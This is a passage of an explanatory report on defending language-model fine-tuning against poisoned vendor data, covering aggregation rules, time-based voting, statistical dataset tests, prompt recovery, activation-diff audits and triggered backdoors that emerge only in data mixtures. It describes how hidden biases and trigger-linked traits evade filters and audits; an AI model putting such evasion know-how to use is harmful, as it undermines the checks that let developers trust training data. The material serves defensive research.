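The medical experiment trained four teachers on the same examples of a useful task, recognizing what a user wants from a short request. One to three of them were also trained on harmful medical advice, and the rest on sound advice. Each teacher trained on harmful advice gave bad answers to about half of the medical questions when used alone. The table shows how many of 80 answers were bad under each method.

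| Method | One bad teacher | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Average of the teachers' adapters | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student trained with the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The students recognized the user's intent in 86% to 88% of test requests, about as often as the teachers and much more often than the base model (66%). The base-relative rule still worked with three bad teachers because a single good teacher could block a harmful change.

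A malicious vendor can use the same veto to block useful lessons. In a separate test, three of four vendors taught the joke ending and the fourth did not, and the minimum rule produced no joke endings in 128 answers. With a quorum of three, a token's score is instead the third-highest probability among the teachers, so three teachers are enough to support it. This restored the joke in 104 of 128 answers. But it also let three bad medical teachers outvote the good one, which is why bad answers rose from 1 to 13 to 36 as the number of bad teachers grew. The company would need a quorum no larger than the number of vendors that teach the useful skill but larger than the number that share any harmful effect, and it doesn't know how many vendors share one.

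Training the student can also undo some of the protection. In another experiment, where five of six teachers had learned from harmful advice, the base-relative rule produced 5 bad medical answers out of 320, and the student trained on its output produced 12. Narang and colleagues caution that other differences between the two runs may have contributed.

Narang and colleagues report an experiment and do not prove any limit on how much a bad vendor can change the student. They also did not test vendors who know the rule and design their data to exploit it. The bad medical teachers had all trained on the same dataset with different random seeds, so they aren't independent vendors. In these studies, nobody tested the random choice among ten models on value shifts, so it has weaker practical evidence, but its ten-point limit covers every attack by one vendor.

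### Counting months

A company that collects data continuously can also measure an attack in time instead of examples. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) let the attacker add or remove any number of examples but limit when the attack takes place. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. The attacker can choose when to act but cannot forge the dates the company records.

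Their defense, temporal aggregation, trains one model per period, such as a month, and takes a vote among the most recent models. If each of 24 models trains on a single month of data, an attack that began three months ago can change at most three votes, even if it poisoned every example since then. An attack that began up to 11 months ago can't overturn a unanimous vote. Each model can also train on several months of data, but then a short attack can affect more models. With three months of data per model, a two-month attack can affect four models.

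Wang and Feizi tested the method on almost 192,000 news headlines from about six years, which the models sorted into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of the predictions was provably safe from attacks that began at most 8 to 11 months earlier. For attacks at any time in the past, the method could cover those lasting at most 6 to 9 months. The duration guarantee is harder to achieve because the attacker can choose the most damaging months.

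Old data can also be out of date. When the researchers trained a model on the latest 12 months of data instead of just the latest month, its accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%. For headlines about colleges, which were scarcer, accuracy rose from 42% to 57%. General advice and temperature conversions probably age more slowly than news, so a company that buys such data may lose less accuracy by keeping old models in the vote.

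Counting time periods helps only if the company has data from before the attack. If it buys all 50,000 examples in one delivery, they all have the same date. If the same biased teacher has written the responses since the first month, the attack is as old as the dataset and every model learns from it. The company must also use the date on which it received each example, because a vendor who later sends a corrected version of last year's data has supplied new data, even if the file has last year's date.

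### When ten vendors are not ten sources

The methods that count vendors all assume the company knows which vendor supplied each example. That is realistic for data bought under contract, but an open dataset may no longer include its contributors' names. Vendors can also subcontract. If all ten get a few hundred responses each from the same small firm, an attacker inside that firm can poison the training data of all ten models.

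One attacker may also pose as several sources. As Wang and Feizi point out, a single user can open many accounts. If the company counts accounts, an attacker can easily open 500 and exceed a limit of 499. Setting up five convincing companies that win contracts is much harder. If two sources might be connected, the company should treat them as one. Combining separate sources only loses a vote, but counting connected sources separately may make the certificate overstate its protection.

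Honest vendors can also share a source of risk without knowing it. Suppose each of ten vendors has a 5% chance of being compromised. If these risks are independent, the chance that five or more are compromised, enough to threaten a unanimous vote, is about one in 16,000. If the 5% risk instead comes from a teacher model that all ten use, the chance is one in twenty.

The consensus method also fails when vendors share a teacher, because the teacher's biases appear in every vendor's data along with the useful skill, and the method keeps both. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement measures support, not correctness, and that their experiments do not show whether independently collected datasets differ enough in practice.

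The company should therefore count the models and firms that its vendors rely on as well as the vendors. If one teacher model serves four of the ten vendors and the company chooses at random among the ten vendors' models, that teacher can have an effect of up to 40 points, rather than ten. To calculate this limit, the company needs each vendor to disclose which models, and preferably which versions, wrote or scored its data.

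A teacher model may become biased only after an update, so it helps to separate data by time period as well as by vendor. If all ten vendors switched to the biased version three months ago, all ten sources are compromised, but only in the last three months of data. If the company trains a separate model on each of 24 months of data and answers with one chosen at random, the update affects three of them and can change the rate of owl answers by at most 12.5 percentage points. The company can use this limit only if it kept each vendor's deliveries separate by month.

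## Check the data and the model where no guarantee applies

If one biased teacher wrote all 50,000 responses, no useful certificate covers the attack. The company can still compare the responses with ones it trusts, work out what they would teach a model, and examine the model after training. How much a clean result from any of these checks should reassure the company depends on how likely that check is to catch the attack, and researchers have measured that likelihood for only a few attacks.

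### Test the dataset as a whole

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defenses that work on the training data, and none reliably stopped their attack. The attack was stronger when a larger share of the data was poisoned. One filter, a language model given a full description of the attack, including the favored entity, flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which such filters flag clean ones. GPT-4.1 Mini trained on data filtered with SPECTRE still named Reagan in 82% of its answers, compared with 78% when a random tenth of the data was removed instead.

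A filter has to decide which examples to remove, and it can't do that reliably when the signal is weak, as in the earlier calculation where the best test was right 51% of the time. A test of the whole dataset only has to decide whether something is wrong with it. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on examples from all four of their main attacks. It sorted new examples as clean or as promoting one of the four causes with about 30% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. Removing every example it labeled as poisoned stopped only the pro-Stalin attack. But suppose that such a classifier labels 20% of clean examples and 30% of pro-Reagan examples as pro-Reagan. In two samples of 2,000, one clean and one poisoned, the difference would be more than seven standard errors.

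This test works because the classifier already knows which direction to check. A company that doesn't know the attacker's cause can represent each response as a list of $d$ numbers and ask whether the average has moved in any direction at all. If each number has variance 1 and the clean average is zero, the average of $n$ clean responses has a squared length of about $d/n$, give or take $\sqrt{2d}/n$. A shift of length $\delta$ adds $\delta^2$. The shift becomes visible when $\delta^2$ is larger than the random variation, which takes on the order of

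$$n \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\delta^2}$$

responses. For 1,000 dimensions and a shift of 0.05, that is about 12,600, up to a constant factor. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) gives a test of this kind and proves that no other can do better by more than a constant. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2022), in *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple*, reach the same rate even if the shifted data also has an unknown covariance. Finding out where the average has moved is much harder and takes on the order of $d/\delta^2$ responses, or 400,000.

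The constant matters in practice. With all 50,000 responses, the random part of the squared length is about 0.02, with a standard deviation such that the 0.0025 added by the shift equals 2.8 standard deviations. The company also has to estimate the clean average from responses it trusts, which adds more noise. The table shows the chance of detecting the shift at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Trusted responses | Direction known | Direction unknown, 1,000 dimensions |
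|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 96% | 8% |
| 50,000 | practically 100% | 40% |
| 200,000 | practically 100% | 70% |
| Unlimited | practically 100% | 84% |

The company will probably have a few thousand trusted responses. That is enough to check a list of suspected causes one by one, but nearly useless for searching in every direction. These responses have to come from outside the purchased dataset, because the two-worlds argument rules out any test that uses the suspect data alone.

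They also have to be comparable. Suppliers often discard some responses for quality, and *Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation* (2025) covers the case where the tester doesn't know what a filter removed. If the filter removed a much smaller share than the shift the tester is looking for, the simple test still works. As the share approaches the size of the shift, testing becomes as hard as estimating the average, and beyond that no amount of data is enough. Ignoring constants, a supplier who quietly drops 5% or more of its responses could therefore make a shift of 0.05 impossible to detect. If the company knows the filter's rule, a different test needs only on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ responses again.

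Honest suppliers also differ, for instance in sentence length or spelling, and those differences could be far larger than 0.05. An alarm therefore means that the two sources differ, which the company may already have expected. A clean result limits how large a shift could be in the features the company measured, but it doesn't cover signals those features leave out, such as patterns in word choice when the features represent only meaning.

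### Describe what a dataset teaches

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a description of the shift. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts describe SALVE, a method that searches for a system prompt under which the untrained model would have been most likely to write the dataset. If a teacher produced the responses under a hidden prompt $s^*$, the average loss under any other prompt $s$ is

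$$L(s) = L(s^*) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

The last term measures how differently the model answers under the two prompts, and it is never negative. With unlimited, unfiltered data from the same model, no prompt can therefore fit better than the one that the teacher received. Nobody can search all possible prompts, so SALVE looks for a good one in stages:

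1. It places 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and tunes them to fit the dataset, while the model's own weights stay fixed.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into readable text.
3. It builds this text one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 16 continuations for each of the four best drafts, scores them all on 256 training examples and keeps the best four.

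A run takes about 1.5 hours on one GPU. The table shows how often the result revealed the trait. For preference data, another language model read each recovered prompt and guessed five ways training might change behavior. The score is the share of attempts in which one of the five guesses matched.

| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Number lists, teacher biased by a prompt | 18 of 20 runs named the animal |
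| Number lists, teacher biased by a steering vector | 22 of 108 runs named the animal |
| Real preference pairs selected for flattery | average score 0.65 |
| Real preference pairs selected for misalignment | average score 0.75 |
| Random preference pairs | almost all scores 0 |

Most of the other search methods Hu and colleagues tried never named the animal in the first experiment. The best of them, which SALVE builds on, named it in 7 of 20 runs. When the researchers mixed the biased number lists with neutral ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same poisoned share that made students begin to prefer it. This is encouraging for the company, because the check would be of little use if it failed at poisoned shares where the attack still worked.

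The false alarms are harder to assess. An empty prompt recovered from random preference pairs scored 0.4 for flattery, so the guessing model must have suggested flattery with no evidence. A company also doesn't know the right answer, so it would have to test all five guesses for every dataset, clean or poisoned. Recovered prompts can also contain invented material, such as the line "I'm very judgmental about carbs" in one from the flattery data.

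SALVE can also detect a trait that the student won't learn. It recovered animal preferences from number lists that hardly changed the Llama students trained on them. Such a warning correctly identifies the teacher's trait but overstates the danger to that student. However, after two changes to the training procedure, the same datasets did pass the preferences on to those students, so the company shouldn't dismiss the warning.

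A clean result from SALVE is reasonable evidence against a strong bias induced with a simple prompt. It is weak evidence against other kinds of bias, because SALVE succeeded in only 22 of 108 runs with steered teachers. In another 36 of those runs, a candidate text named the animal, but the search dropped it because a different text fit the data better. One prompt can describe only the strongest effects of a dataset, and in the running case the strongest effect may be something ordinary such as brevity.

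Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, predict a bias with less compute. Before training the model on a dataset, they run it on the data, average its internal activations, and add that average to its activations while asking it about its favorites. The table compares their predictions for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with the rates measured after training.

| Favorite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
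|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and a judging model found nothing in any of these datasets. The prediction took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training, and for Reagan even four examples were enough to predict a rise. But it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added average and reported the best result. A company that doesn't know the answer can't choose the strength that way. They tested only fully poisoned datasets and asked only about the relevant topic, so a clean prediction doesn't rule out a bias in mixed data or on a topic the company didn't ask about.

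### Harmless alone, harmful in a mixture

All these methods examine one dataset, but a dataset's effect can depend on what the company mixes it with. Clarke and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 poisoned number lists linked to a trigger, and the planted trait, answering in German, never appeared. When they added 100,000 clean number lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the trigger, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect.

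In training sets of 30,000 examples, the trait was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and absent when none or all were. Similar patterns appeared in a language model that picked up a 19th-century persona and in a classifier of handwritten digits, so the effect doesn't require subliminal learning. In another experiment, the share of misaligned answers under a particular system prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the training set included contrasting clean examples.

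They explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Training favors the explanation that requires the smaller change to the model, which is the task, and an ordinary chat question doesn't involve that task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the model learns a fraction

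$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

of the trait. Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, while $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 3\%$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, and adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

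The experiments mostly agree with the formula. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data removed the German answers completely, although in the misalignment experiment it preserved part of the effect. The formula doesn't explain why 50,000 poisoned examples were enough to teach a Gemma model the trait without any clean data, or why the trait failed to appear under plain gradient descent. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and they worked mainly with two small language models and one training method.

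The effect needs a trigger. In nine settings of the German experiment, removing the trigger from the data also removed the trait, so these results give no reason to expect clean data to strengthen a value shift that is always on. But a trigger can arise by accident, for example if one vendor's prompts all follow the same template. Even if a test of that vendor's 5,000 examples finds no problem, they could still do harm when mixed with the other 45,000. The company should therefore also test the model trained on the full mixture, using prompts in each vendor's format. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such templates before mixing, but they haven't tested this.

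### Compare the model before and after training

After training a model, the company can look for what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues run the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text and subtract one model's internal activations from the other's. Converting the average difference into words often reveals the subject of the training data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that the same kind of comparison can reveal a preference for an animal that a model picked up from lists of numbers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) refines the method by estimating how the difference would affect the model's last layer before converting it into words.

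These methods work best if the training data had a narrow subject. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), comparing activations becomes less effective when the training set also contains unrelated data, as most commercial datasets do. If the readout shows only brevity and politeness, the company has learned what the largest changes were, but a smaller one may have gone undetected.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) try to amplify a hidden bias before looking for it. They attach a small set of adjustable vectors to the original model and train them to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The vectors can't store every difference between the two models, so they capture mainly the most consistent one. If that difference is the bias, the imitation shows it more clearly than the suspect model does.

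Their suspect models had three billion parameters and favored either owls or the soft drink Fanta, but only when the topic came up. They used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions the suspect and another grades the conversation. Petri identified the owl bias in 37% of sessions with the suspect model and 70% with the imitation. For Fanta, the rate rose from 33% to 100%. Imitations with more capacity were much less useful, and Petri identified the owl bias less often in them than in the suspect model.

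The test favored the method in one respect, because the biases came from a system prompt and the adjustable vectors act on the model in a similar way. Talaei and colleagues report similar gains after further training on top of the bias, and with a second model family. But if the most consistent change is the one the company intended, the small imitation may reproduce that change and leave out the bias. A clean result is therefore most convincing when the intended change was small.

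A company that has several datasets from the same teacher can use the teacher's consistency against it. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset and record the change in its weights. Useful skills should vary from task to task, while a trait of the teacher should appear in every change to a similar degree. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ the covariance of the changes across datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is

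$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}.$$

When the directions vary independently, this divides the average change along each one by its variance. Suppose a skill contributes 10 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and a trait contributes 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average change points mostly toward the skill, but after the division the skill's weight is $10/25 = 0.4$ and the trait's is $1/0.01 = 100$.

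They tested this on animal preferences in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, using ten tasks that included number lists, news summaries and math problems. They estimated the direction for each task from the other nine. In the tasks where they measured performance, removing that direction from the model's weights suppressed the preference while performance held up. Pushing the model far along the same direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so the company wouldn't need to guess the trait in advance.

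Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the trait if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and varies independently of the skills. The calculation always returns a direction, even for an honest teacher, and they describe it as a screening procedure. A house style that the company requested in every dataset would also be consistent and could dominate the result. If amplifying the direction changes nothing, the teacher probably passed on no trait that meets the theorem's conditions. That wouldn't rule out a trait that only some tasks transmit, and Egan and colleagues didn't test traits that need a trigger.

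### Question the trained model

The simplest audit is to ask the model about its preferences. Draganov and colleagues asked their models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had a judging model flag anything that seemed off. It flagged 100% of evaluations for the simple attack and 30% for clean controls. The audit worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger. Petri's scores barely differed between poisoned and clean models, with or without a trigger, and having the models complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to" produced mixed results.

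A false-alarm rate of 30% is a serious problem if poisoning is rare. If one model in twenty is poisoned and these rates hold in general, only about 15% of flagged models are poisoned. A clean result is more informative because this audit missed none of the simple attacks, but that applies only to attacks as strong as those tested. People also struggle with this task when they don't know what to look for. *Diff Mining* describes a contest with 52 hidden biases in which some teams failed after tens of hours.

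Asking more questions makes small shifts easier to detect, and answers are much cheaper to collect than trusted training data. To distinguish a model that recommends a product 52% of the time from one that recommends it 50% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss, the company needs about 13,500 answers from each model. The comparison model should be a clean control trained for the same task. Several control runs are better than one, because two clean runs could easily differ by two percentage points.

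If the company finds no difference, it can reject a drift of two points or more for that product, under the system prompt and wording it tested. The result doesn't extend to other products, or to prompts containing a trigger the company didn't test.
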